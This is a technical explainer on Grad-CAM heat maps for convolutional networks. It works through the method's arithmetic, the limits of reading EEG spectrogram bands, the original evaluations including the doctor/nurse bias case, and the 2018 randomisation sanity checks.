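# Grad-CAM explanations of convolutional networks: tests of faithfulness and the reading of frequency bands

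## How Grad-CAM makes its map, and what would make the map faithful

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a method for explaining the output of a convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used to classify images and recorded signals. Given an input and a class, such as a photograph and the class "tiger cat", it produces a heat map over the input, in which the warm regions are those that, according to the method, supported the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, presented it as a generalisation of class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) had published in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Many other methods build on these two. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that propose, refine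 or analyse such maps, excluding applied papers that only show one.

People usually draw a Grad-CAM map because they suspect that a classifier is relying on the wrong part of the image. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) mentions two such cases, in which classifiers recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by a metal token. A heat map helps to catch such a classifier only if it highlights the watermark when the classifier has used it. Whether Grad-CAM does so reliably depends on the fairly simple arithmetic that produces the map.

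### Feature maps, scores and gradients

A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned numbers, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the filter by the patch underneath, adds up the products and records one number. The numbers from one filter form a grid called a feature map. A high value in a cell means, roughly, that the filter's pattern is present in the cell's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect that cell. Networks stack many of these layers and shrink the grids along the way, so a deep feature map has few cells, each with a large receptive field.

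The network computes a raw number for each class, called the class score. A final function, the softmax, then converts these scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM uses the class score before this conversion.

The gradient of the class score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every cell of every feature map in a layer. An older method, the saliency map, takes the gradient for each input pixel instead, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the result tends to be noisy.

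A gradient measures how a score responds to tiny changes around the current input. Eshghi and colleagues point out that this local sensitivity need not be causal contribution. If the evidence for a class is so strong that the score has levelled off, removing a little of it changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero at the place the prediction depends on.

### From gradients to a heat map

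The user first picks a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. A forward pass gives the layer's feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ and the class score $y^c$. A backward pass gives the gradient of $y^c$ for each cell, $g_{ij}^k=\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$, where $i$ and $j$ are the cell's row and column. Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map, which leaves a single weight for that map:

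$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}^k$$

It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets every negative total to zero. The function that does the last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit):

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM produces a grid as coarse as the feature maps. Software enlarges it to the size of the input, rescales its values and overlays them on the picture as colours.

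A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the layer have two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with these values and gradients:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients of the first map average 0.5 and those of the second average −0.5. The weighted sum, and then its positive part, are

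$$0.5A^1-0.5A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

So the top-left quarter of the picture comes out hot, the bottom-left quarter lukewarm and the right half blank.

Both gradients in the lukewarm quarter are zero, so a small change there in either feature map would not change the score. Yet the cell has colour, because averaging gave each whole map a weight that came from the gradients in its top row. Draelos and Carin identify this as the method's weak point. After averaging, each feature map's pattern enters the sum either unchanged or exactly reversed, whatever the gradients were at individual cells. Their variant, HiResCAM, which is discussed in a later section, multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell.

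### Where the averaging does no harm

For one type of network the averaging loses nothing, and this is the type for which Zhou and colleagues devised CAM. Such a network replaces each of its last feature maps by the mean of its cells, a step called global average pooling, and feeds the means to one linear layer. Write $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$, and leave out the constant bias term, as they do. The class score is then

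$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

The second form only changes the order of the sums, but it is the whole idea of CAM. The bracket holds one number for each position, and those numbers make up the class activation map:

$$L^c_{\text{CAM}}=\sum_k w_k^c A^k$$

The score is the mean of this map, so each cell of the map states exactly how much its position added to the score or took away from it. (Zhou and colleagues sum over positions where this version averages, which alters the result only by a constant factor.)

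Now take the gradient. Raising one cell of map $k$ by a small amount raises the score by $w_k^c/Z$ times that amount, and it makes no difference which cell it is. All the gradients within a map are equal, their average is again $w_k^c/Z$, and therefore

$$\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k=\frac{1}{Z}\,L^c_{\text{CAM}}$$

Rescaling the colours removes the factor $1/Z$, so the only remaining difference between Grad-CAM and the original CAM is the ReLU, which CAM lacks. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) state this difference in *Grad-CAM*, a short companion paper.

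The same small example shows that two networks can have the same Grad-CAM map even when a cell contributes differently to their scores. A CAM-type network with the same two feature maps and weights of 2 and −2 has gradients of 0.5 in every cell of the first map and −0.5 in every cell of the second, so its Grad-CAM map is the one above. The feature maps have means of 1.5 and 1, so the score is 2 × 1.5 − 2 × 1 = 1. A second network skips the pooling and gives each cell its own weight in the linear layer, equal to that cell's gradient in the first, uneven calculation. Its score is 4 − 3 = 1, and its Grad-CAM map is the same. The bottom-left cell contributes 0.5 to the score in the pooled network and nothing in the second, but Grad-CAM colours it the same in both.

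CAM is exact, but most networks of its time did not end in the way it requires. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of well-known image classifiers with pooling and train the networks further, which in most cases lowered classification performance by 1 to 2 percentage points. Grad-CAM works on any convolutional network without modification or retraining, and on outputs other than classes, such as a word in an image caption. Where several layers lie between the chosen feature maps and the score, though, the weight $\alpha_k^c$ is only a straight-line approximation to everything those layers do. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) therefore classes Grad-CAM as a proxy for the network's decision mechanism rather than a direct readout of it.

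### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can locate the cat in a photograph but is too coarse to show which features of the cat mattered. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an existing method that carries gradients back to the pixels and, at each ReLU, keeps a gradient only where both it and the activation are positive. Guided backpropagation shows edges and textures sharply, but its images for different classes are nearly identical. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights both animals whichever class the user asks about.

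Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the input and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation image. For "tiger cat", the product shows stripes, ears and eyes, and the dog disappears. All the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, while Grad-CAM determines how strongly each region shows. This distinction is important when the two methods perform differently in a test.

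### What each choice does to the picture

Grad-CAM's formulas do not specify which convolutional layer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one, arguing that deep convolutional layers respond to object parts and still retain position, which the fully connected layers after them lose. When they applied the method to shallower layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps marked the object less and less accurately. Cells in shallow layers have small receptive fields and respond to local texture. In a 200-layer residual network, the map changed little from one layer to the next except where the network reduces the size of its feature maps. Two papers that apply Grad-CAM to different layers may therefore show different maps for the same network and input.

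Deeper layers produce coarser maps. The last maps of VGG-16 and AlexNet measure 14 by 14 cells in this work, and those of GoogLeNet, another classifier, 7 by 7. In an image 224 pixels wide, each of the 14 columns corresponds to 16 pixels, and a cell's receptive field is generally wider than that. Thin objects are therefore harder to capture. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which the map missed the bicycles, and suggest the coarse grid as the reason.

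The positive-part step (ReLU) removes evidence against the class. The Grad-CAM paper justifies this on the grounds that negative regions probably belong to other classes. The step does make the maps cleaner, and removing it raised the error rate at drawing a box around the named object from 59.65% to 74.98%. But in the worked example, the top-right cell held −1.5, further from zero than any cell except the hottest, and it ends up as blank as the bottom-right cell, where nothing happened. A blank region in a Grad-CAM map can therefore mean either "irrelevant" or "strongly against". Flipping the sign of the gradients before averaging recovers the lost evidence. The resulting map, which the paper calls a counterfactual explanation, shows the regions whose removal would make the network more confident of the class.

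Enlarging the grid adds no information. The usual technique, bilinear interpolation, fills the space between cells with a smooth blend of their values, which produces the soft round blobs. The blending creates the edge of a blob, so the grid can't support a claim that the warm region stops exactly at the border of an organ, or at 8 Hz. Laying the grid over the input also assumes that a cell in the top-left corner of the feature map corresponds to the top-left corner of the input, which is approximately true in ordinary convolutional networks.

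Researchers commonly rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so its highest value is always fully red. A map that peaks at 2 then looks as red as one that peaks at 0.002, and a class with almost no support can have a vivid map. The redness of two maps can be compared only if they share a scale. Averaging rescaled maps over many recordings also gives each recording equal weight, however weak its support for the class. The direction of the colour scale is a convention too. In the opening figure of Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks support for the class in the Grad-CAM maps, while blue marks it in the maps made by covering parts of the image.

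### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that writers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language, but the same distinction applies to heat maps. A heat map is faithful to the extent that the regions it marks match what the output depends on.

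*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that labels a husky as a wolf because there is snow behind it. A map that highlights the snow is faithful, though most viewers would find it a strange account of how to recognise a wolf. A map that highlights the animal's face is plausible but unfaithful, and it is more dangerous because it hides the fault that the user wanted to find. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge reading a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and they suggest that this may be the worst case.

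People therefore cannot establish that a map is faithful by looking at it and judging that it seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to scoring a map against an expert's outline. The outline shows where the expert thinks the evidence lies, but a network that has learned a shortcut uses something else. Agreement between the map and the outline suggests that the network uses the expert's evidence only if we already trust the map.

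They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. Heat maps have a further limit because they give each region its own amount of importance, which assumes that regions contribute independently. A heat map therefore can't properly represent a network that responds only when two things occur together, however the colours are computed.

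Since no one can observe the true account directly, researchers fall back on indirect tests. The ones in the following sections belong to three families:

- A randomisation test makes the network's weights or its training labels random and checks that the map changes.
- A removal test takes out the parts that the map marks as important and checks that the output changes more than it does when other parts go.
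- A known-answer test uses data or a network that researchers built so that they know the relevant part of the input beforehand.

No single test establishes that a map is faithful. A map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong place, so passing a randomisation test is only weak evidence of faithfulness. When removing part of the input lowers the output, Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether evidence went missing or the damaged input resembled nothing in the training data. Even when a known answer is planted in the data, a trained network may have found another cue that its makers overlooked. Building the network by hand avoids this problem but makes the test less realistic. Tests can also disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open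 problem, because each test rests on its own assumptions and the results vary with the task and the model.

### Spectrograms and brain-wave bands

Grad-CAM also works on networks that read a raw signal, such as a voltage recorded from the scalp. Each feature map in such a network is a single row of cells along the time axis, so the same formulas give a strip that shows which moments supported the class. Researchers often convert the signal into a spectrogram first, a picture with time running across, frequency running up and energy shown as brightness. To make one, they cut the signal into short, usually overlapping stretches, calculate each stretch's energy at each frequency, and set the results side by side as columns. A steady hum appears as a horizontal line and a click as a vertical one.

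On a spectrogram, a warm-colored horizontal stripe in the Grad-CAM map seems to mark a range of frequencies. Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain waves through electrodes on the scalp, and the frequency ranges of these waves have traditional names. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives the ranges in round numbers and links delta to deep sleep, theta to drowsiness, alpha to relaxed alertness and beta to focused alertness, while the meaning of gamma is still disputed. *EEG Frequency Bands in Psychiatric Disorders* compares the limits used in 184 studies of the resting brain. The table shows the round numbers alongside the typical limits in those studies and the lowest starting point and highest end point that any of them used.

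| Band | Round limits (Hz) | Typical limits in 184 studies (Hz) | Lowest start to highest end (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0–4 | 1.3–3.5 | 0–6 |
| Theta | 4–8 | 4–7.5 | 2.5–8 |
| Alpha | 8–13 | 8–13 | 6–14 |
| Beta | 13–31 | 12.5–30 | 12–50 |
| Gamma | above 32 | 30–40 | 20–100 |

The most common definition of a band appeared in only 30 to 50% of the studies, depending on the band. A stripe at 7.8 Hz is theta under the round-number limits but alpha under those in *Traumatic Brain Injury Detection Using Electrophysiological Methods*, where alpha starts at 7.5 Hz. That scheme also ends delta at 2.5 Hz and starts theta at 3.5 Hz, so activity at 3 Hz has no name. *Functional analysis within latent states* denies that the traditional bands correspond to functionally distinct kinds of brain activity and keeps their names only as familiar labels for frequency ranges.

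The coarse grid makes this worse. If a spectrogram covers 0 to 50 Hz and the last feature maps have 14 rows, each row spans about 3.6 Hz, nearly the whole width of the theta band. With 7 rows, each spans about 7 Hz, which is wider than the theta or alpha band. Smoothly enlarging the map hides how few rows it had.

Activity in a frequency band may also come from a source other than the physiology that the band's name suggests. *Traduzione e adattamento alla lingua italiana del glossario dei termini* (Strigaro, Bisulli and colleagues, 2022), an Italian translation of a clinical glossary, defines the alpha band only by its frequencies, 8 to 13 Hz. It reserves "alpha rhythm" for activity at those frequencies over the back of the head in a waking person, which shows best with the eyes closed and weakens with attention. The glossary also lists sources outside the brain that add voltage to the recording,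 including blinks, muscle contractions and the heartbeat. If a classifier has learned to tell patients from healthy people by jaw tension, even a perfectly faithful map will mark the frequencies of jaw muscle activity.

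## The first evaluation: object location, human trust and agreement with occlusion

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, most of their tests either compared its maps with the positions of objects that people had outlined or measured people's judgements of the maps. A map can do well on these tests without being faithful. One test compared the maps with the network's behaviour by hiding parts of the image and recording the change in the class score. The team also used the maps to find a fault in a classifier's training data.

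### Drawing a box around the object

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its localisation challenge, an answer is correct only if it gives the right class for the object and a box that sufficiently overlaps the annotated one. Selvaraju and colleagues used a VGG-16 network trained only on class labels. They computed a Grad-CAM map for each predicted class, kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

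When only the network's first guess counted, Grad-CAM's localization error was 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM. The error was 61.12% for boxes from plain pixel gradients and 70.92% for c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), which traces a class back through the network as a set of probabilities. These figures use ten crops of each image, while the 59.65% in the previous section uses one.

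Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM probably comes from the classifier. CAM needed a modified VGG-16, which misclassified 33.40% of the images, compared with 30.38% for the original network, and a wrong class counts as an error even if the box is correct. Among the images that each network classified correctly, CAM's box was right about 64% of the time and Grad-CAM's about 62%. With five guesses allowed, CAM had the lower error, 45.14% against 46.41%. GoogLeNet already ends in the pooling and single linear layer that CAM requires, so both methods can run on the same network, and Selvaraju and colleagues found identical errors of 60.09% there. Grad-CAM therefore locates objects about as well as CAM without requiring retraining, which is a practical gain but little evidence of faithfulness.

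A change that discards information can improve the score on the challenge. In one variant, Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every gradient with its absolute value, which erases the difference between a feature that supports the class and one that counts against it. The error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%, although they remark that the maps looked a bit worse. They also note that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the score hardly tests whether a map can tell classes apart. A program that found the main object in any photograph would do well, even if it used nothing from the classifier except the predicted label.

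### The pointing game

Scenes with several objects make a harder test. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), the paper that proposed c-MWP, introduced the pointing game for this purpose. The tester chooses a class present in the image, finds the highest point of the map for that class and counts a hit if the point lies on an object of the class. The score is the share of trials that are hits.

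The same paper reports a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, because people tend to put their subject in the middle. It scores 27.7% on COCO, whose scenes are more crowded.

The original game does not penalise a map for highlighting an object that is absent from the image, so Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules. They drew maps for the network's five most likely classes and allowed a class to be rejected if the highest value in its map fell below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the image counted as a hit. With a network adapted to COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

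These scores combine locating objects that are present with rejecting predicted classes that are absent. If a photograph contains two annotated classes, at least three of the five predicted classes are absent, and their maps can score a hit only by being rejected. The 70.58% therefore counts correct rejections as well as maps that pointed at the right object, so it is not comparable with the 27.7% for the image centre. Rejection depends on the map's raw maximum, which is lost when software rescales the map for display.

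A map can miss the object in the pointing game and still be faithful to the classifier. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that the misses may be the most instructive cases, because they can show a classifier using the background. It still defends the game as a rough check, because if existing methods score highly, the classifiers probably do rely on the objects to a significant degree. That inference is only as strong as the methods' margin over a baseline that always points to the image centre. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends running the game alongside a test of which regions matter to the classifier. A map that fails the game but passes that test suggests that the classifier works in an effective but unexpected way.

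### What people could tell from the pictures

For the first human study, Selvaraju and colleagues used PASCAL images with exactly two annotated classes, such as a horse and a person. They showed 43 online workers an explanation for one of the classes and asked which of the two it depicted. The study covered 90 combinations of image and class and four kinds of explanation, with nine ratings for each picture. Workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation, raised their accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37%.

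Random guessing between the two options would score 50%. Guided backpropagation scored below that, and Guided Grad-CAM scored only 11 points above it. The study supports the claim that multiplying the detailed pictures by the Grad-CAM map makes them more specific to a class. It didn't test the plain Grad-CAM heat map, which most later papers print.

In the trust study, 54 workers compared two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet (mean average precision of 79.09 and 69.20). Each worker saw one explanation from each network for an image that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

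People preferred the pictures from the better network, and Grad-CAM strengthened that preference a little. Because the study compared only one pair of networks, it is hard to know whether the workers detected reliability or just liked VGG-16's pictures. A more demanding study would include a poor network with attractive maps.

Restricting the images to correct predictions also affects the results. *HIVE* (2021), a later human study, asked participants to use explanations to pick the correct class out of four. Participants shown Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network had been right and 26.4% when it had been wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) asked 150 online workers to guess which incorrect label a network had given an image. Showing them visual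 explanations lowered their accuracy by roughly 10%.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which people estimated ages from photographs with a model's help. The model's predictions improved their accuracy, but adding visual explanations did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust, whether or not the explanations were generated at random. If people trust a model equally with a real map and a random one, we can't use their trust to judge which map is faithful.

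### Hiding patches of the image

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as a standard that comes from the network itself. The experimenter covers a patch of the photograph, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. Repeating this across the image shows how much the score depends on each patch. Occlusion is much slower than Grad-CAM because each patch requires a separate run.

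Selvaraju and colleagues compared five kinds of explanation with occlusion on 2,510 PASCAL images. For each image, they calculated the rank correlation between the brightness of patches in the explanation and the change in score from occluding them, then averaged the correlations over the images.

| Explanation | Average rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
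| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

A rank correlation ignores the sizes of the numbers and compares only their order. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In the most common version, Spearman's, $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of patch $i$, and for $n$ patches without ties

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

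Suppose a photograph has only seven patches, with these ranks:

| Patch | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by brightness on the map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rank by fall in score when hidden | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The squared differences add up to 42, so $\rho = 1 - 252/336 = 0.25$, almost exactly Grad-CAM's average. Patch E, which mattered most to the network, is only fifth on the map, while Patch B is second on the map but second to last in importance to the network. Of the 21 possible pairs of patches, 12 come in the same order in both rows, where random ordering would average 10.5. The squared correlation is about 0.06, so one ranking accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

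An average correlation of 0.254 shows that the maps contain some information about what the score depends on. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 2,510 separate images can't be more than about 0.02, and chance would not produce 0.254. But the average doesn't show how much the agreement varies between images. Grad-CAM might track occlusion closely on some images and not at all on others, and a person looking at one map can't tell which kind it is. The result therefore doesn't justify concluding from a warm patch on a map that the network relied on that part of the image.

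Flaws in occlusion probably cause some of the disagreement. Hiding a patch of empty sky barely changes the score, so the order of such patches is mostly noise, yet it counts as much as the order of the important ones. If both of a cat's ears are visible, hiding one may make no difference because the other is enough. A map that correctly highlights both ears then agrees less with occlusion.

The result also depends on how the experimenter masks the image. Selvaraju and colleagues tried masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide for their illustrations and preferred 35, as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that such tests are sensitive to patch size, the replacement for the hidden pixels and the choice of class. Even a perfectly faithful map would score below 1, by an unknown amount. When Selvaraju and colleagues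 repeated the comparison on a network that answers questions about photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.60 and guided backpropagation 0.42.

The correlation of 0.254 may also overstate Grad-CAM's faithfulness. Both Grad-CAM and occlusion tend to pick out the main object, which is usually near the middle in PASCAL photographs. A fixed blob in the centre, the same for every image and every network, would probably correlate with occlusion too. The five explanations compared don't include such a blob, so we can't tell how much of the agreement depends on information about the network.

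Selvaraju and colleagues conclude from the ranking that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. The comparison with CAM is hard to interpret, though, because on the same network its maps differ from Grad-CAM's only by the ReLU. The gap between 0.254 and 0.208 therefore probably reflects the ReLU or the modified network that CAM needs. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that scores of this general kind can be statistically unreliable and rankings based on them untrustworthy. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, that scores better than leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness.

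Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability near zero. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked them correctly, which the team counts as robustness. But this also means that the maps looked convincing for classes to which the network gave almost no probability. They could still be faithful, because Grad-CAM explains the raw class score, and the cat's score may have stayed high while the airliner's rose above it. The map alone doesn't show whether that happened.

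### Doctors and nurses

In the paper's most persuasive case, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The classifier did well on held-out search results, but its accuracy was lower than expected, at 82%, on a test set with the same mix of men and women in both professions.

Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. Its errors were consistent with this, as it had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The team then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so a rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right on about 85% of the search results but only half of the balanced test set.

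The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained the model. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%, and the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

This is stronger evidence than a good-looking map because the conclusion does not depend on trusting the map. The map suggested that the network relied on gender. If so, making gender useless during training should improve accuracy on the balanced test, which can be measured without any maps. This prediction could have failed. If the faces had been highlighted merely because Grad-CAM tends to mark faces, there would have been no particular reason to expect rebalancing to help. The white coats highlighted in the new maps are much weaker evidence, since they are convincing only to someone who already trusts the maps.

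The experiment supports the claim about gender better than the claim about location. A network can pick up gender from clothing or build as well as from the face, and rebalancing would remove the advantage of those cues too. To test the claim about location, the team could have covered the faces and checked whether the errors changed. The improvement might also come partly from the new photographs, regardless of the gender of the people in them. The team could check this with a control run that swaps in the same number of new images but keeps the original proportions of men and women.

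## Randomised weights and labels: the 2018 sanity checks and the dispute over them

The correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion had no baseline, so a fixed blob in the middle of every photograph might have scored as well. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a different kind of baseline, the map that the same method produces for a network that has learned nothing useful. If that map resembles the trained network's map, nobody can use the method to find out what the trained network learned.

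A comparison with edge detectors motivated the 2018 sanity checks. An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet its outline of a bird in a photograph looks strikingly like the output of several attribution methods. Someone who expects a classifier to use the bird could easily accept that outline as an explanation of the classifier's decision.

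### The two tests

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should depend on them. For a linear function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. For a deep network, it takes an experiment to find out whether the map changes with the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues compute a trained network's map for an image, then replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and compute the map again. They continue downwards, randomising one more layer at each step until the whole network is random, and compare each new map with the original. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as they were, which shows how much the map depends on that layer alone. One of the networks they tested was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose five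 best guesses include the right label 93.9% of the time. They randomised it in 17 steps. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one not, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

For the label test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a small network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. Because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the pictures, the network can reach that score only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The team then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argued that if a map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

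### Measuring the change

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two of the measures are rank correlations, one on the signed values of the pixels and one on their absolute values. If four pixels have the values 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and −4, 3, −2 and 1 afterwards, their order by absolute value is unchanged and that correlation is 1. Their order by signed value is reversed, so the other correlation is −1. The pixels that counted for the class now count against it, and vice versa.

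The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps $A$ and $B$ window by window, with windows 5 pixels wide in this work. Within a window, $\mu$ is the mean of a map, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the two maps:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

The first factor is close to 1 if the windows are equally bright on average, and the second is close to 1 if their values rise and fall together. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly blank.

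The remaining measure correlates histograms of gradients, which here are changes in brightness from one pixel to the next rather than gradients of the class score. The software divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and correlates these records between the two maps. The correlation is high if edges run the same way in the same places.

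To see what a low value looks like, the team compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

### Which maps changed

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected patches |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Looks different but still covers most of the digit |
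| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Fails |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline of the object remains, signs change |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass the checks, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable pictures for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights.

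Guided Grad-CAM fails the sanity checks because its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. This affects the trust study in the previous section, where workers preferred VGG-16 to AlexNet even when they saw only guided backpropagation images. If such images depend mostly on the photograph and the arrangement of the layers, the workers may have been rating the architecture rather than anything the networks had learned. Repeating the study with untrained copies of both networks would be an easy way to test this.

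The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients are mixed. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the input. For Inception v3, the bird's outline stayed visible after many steps of randomisation. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. These methods therefore pass or fail depending on whether the tester keeps the signs.

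Although Grad-CAM passed, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the original by SSIM as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and all three curves cluster at the top of the plot. The measure may be responsible. A Grad-CAM map is a small grid, smoothly enlarged, so it is nearly flat within a window of 5 pixels. Suppose the variance in each window is a tenth of $C_2$. Even if one map slopes up exactly where the other slopes down, SSIM's second factor is $(1-0.2)/(1+0.2)$, or about 0.67. Where both maps are blank, SSIM is exactly 1. It's also possible that the warm region stayed close to where it was, and the SSIM curve alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

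### Why outlines survive

An untrained network can produce an edge map because of how convolution works. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose positions have an active ReLU, so it depends only on which ReLUs around the pixel are active.

A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Take the values 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8, with one edge in the middle, and an arbitrary filter with weights −2, 1 and 0.5. Over the flat stretches the filter gives −1 or −4, and the ReLU is off. At the two positions next to the edge it gives 2 and 8, and the ReLU is on. The gradient for the eight pixels comes out as

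$$0,\;0,\;-2,\;-1,\;1.5,\;0.5,\;0,\;0$$

The gradient is zero except around the edge. A different filter would change its values, but it would still be constant within each flat stretch. This network has learned nothing, yet its map outlines whatever is in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in networks with many layers. They also cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, in which guided backpropagation appears to recover part of the input image instead of explaining the class.

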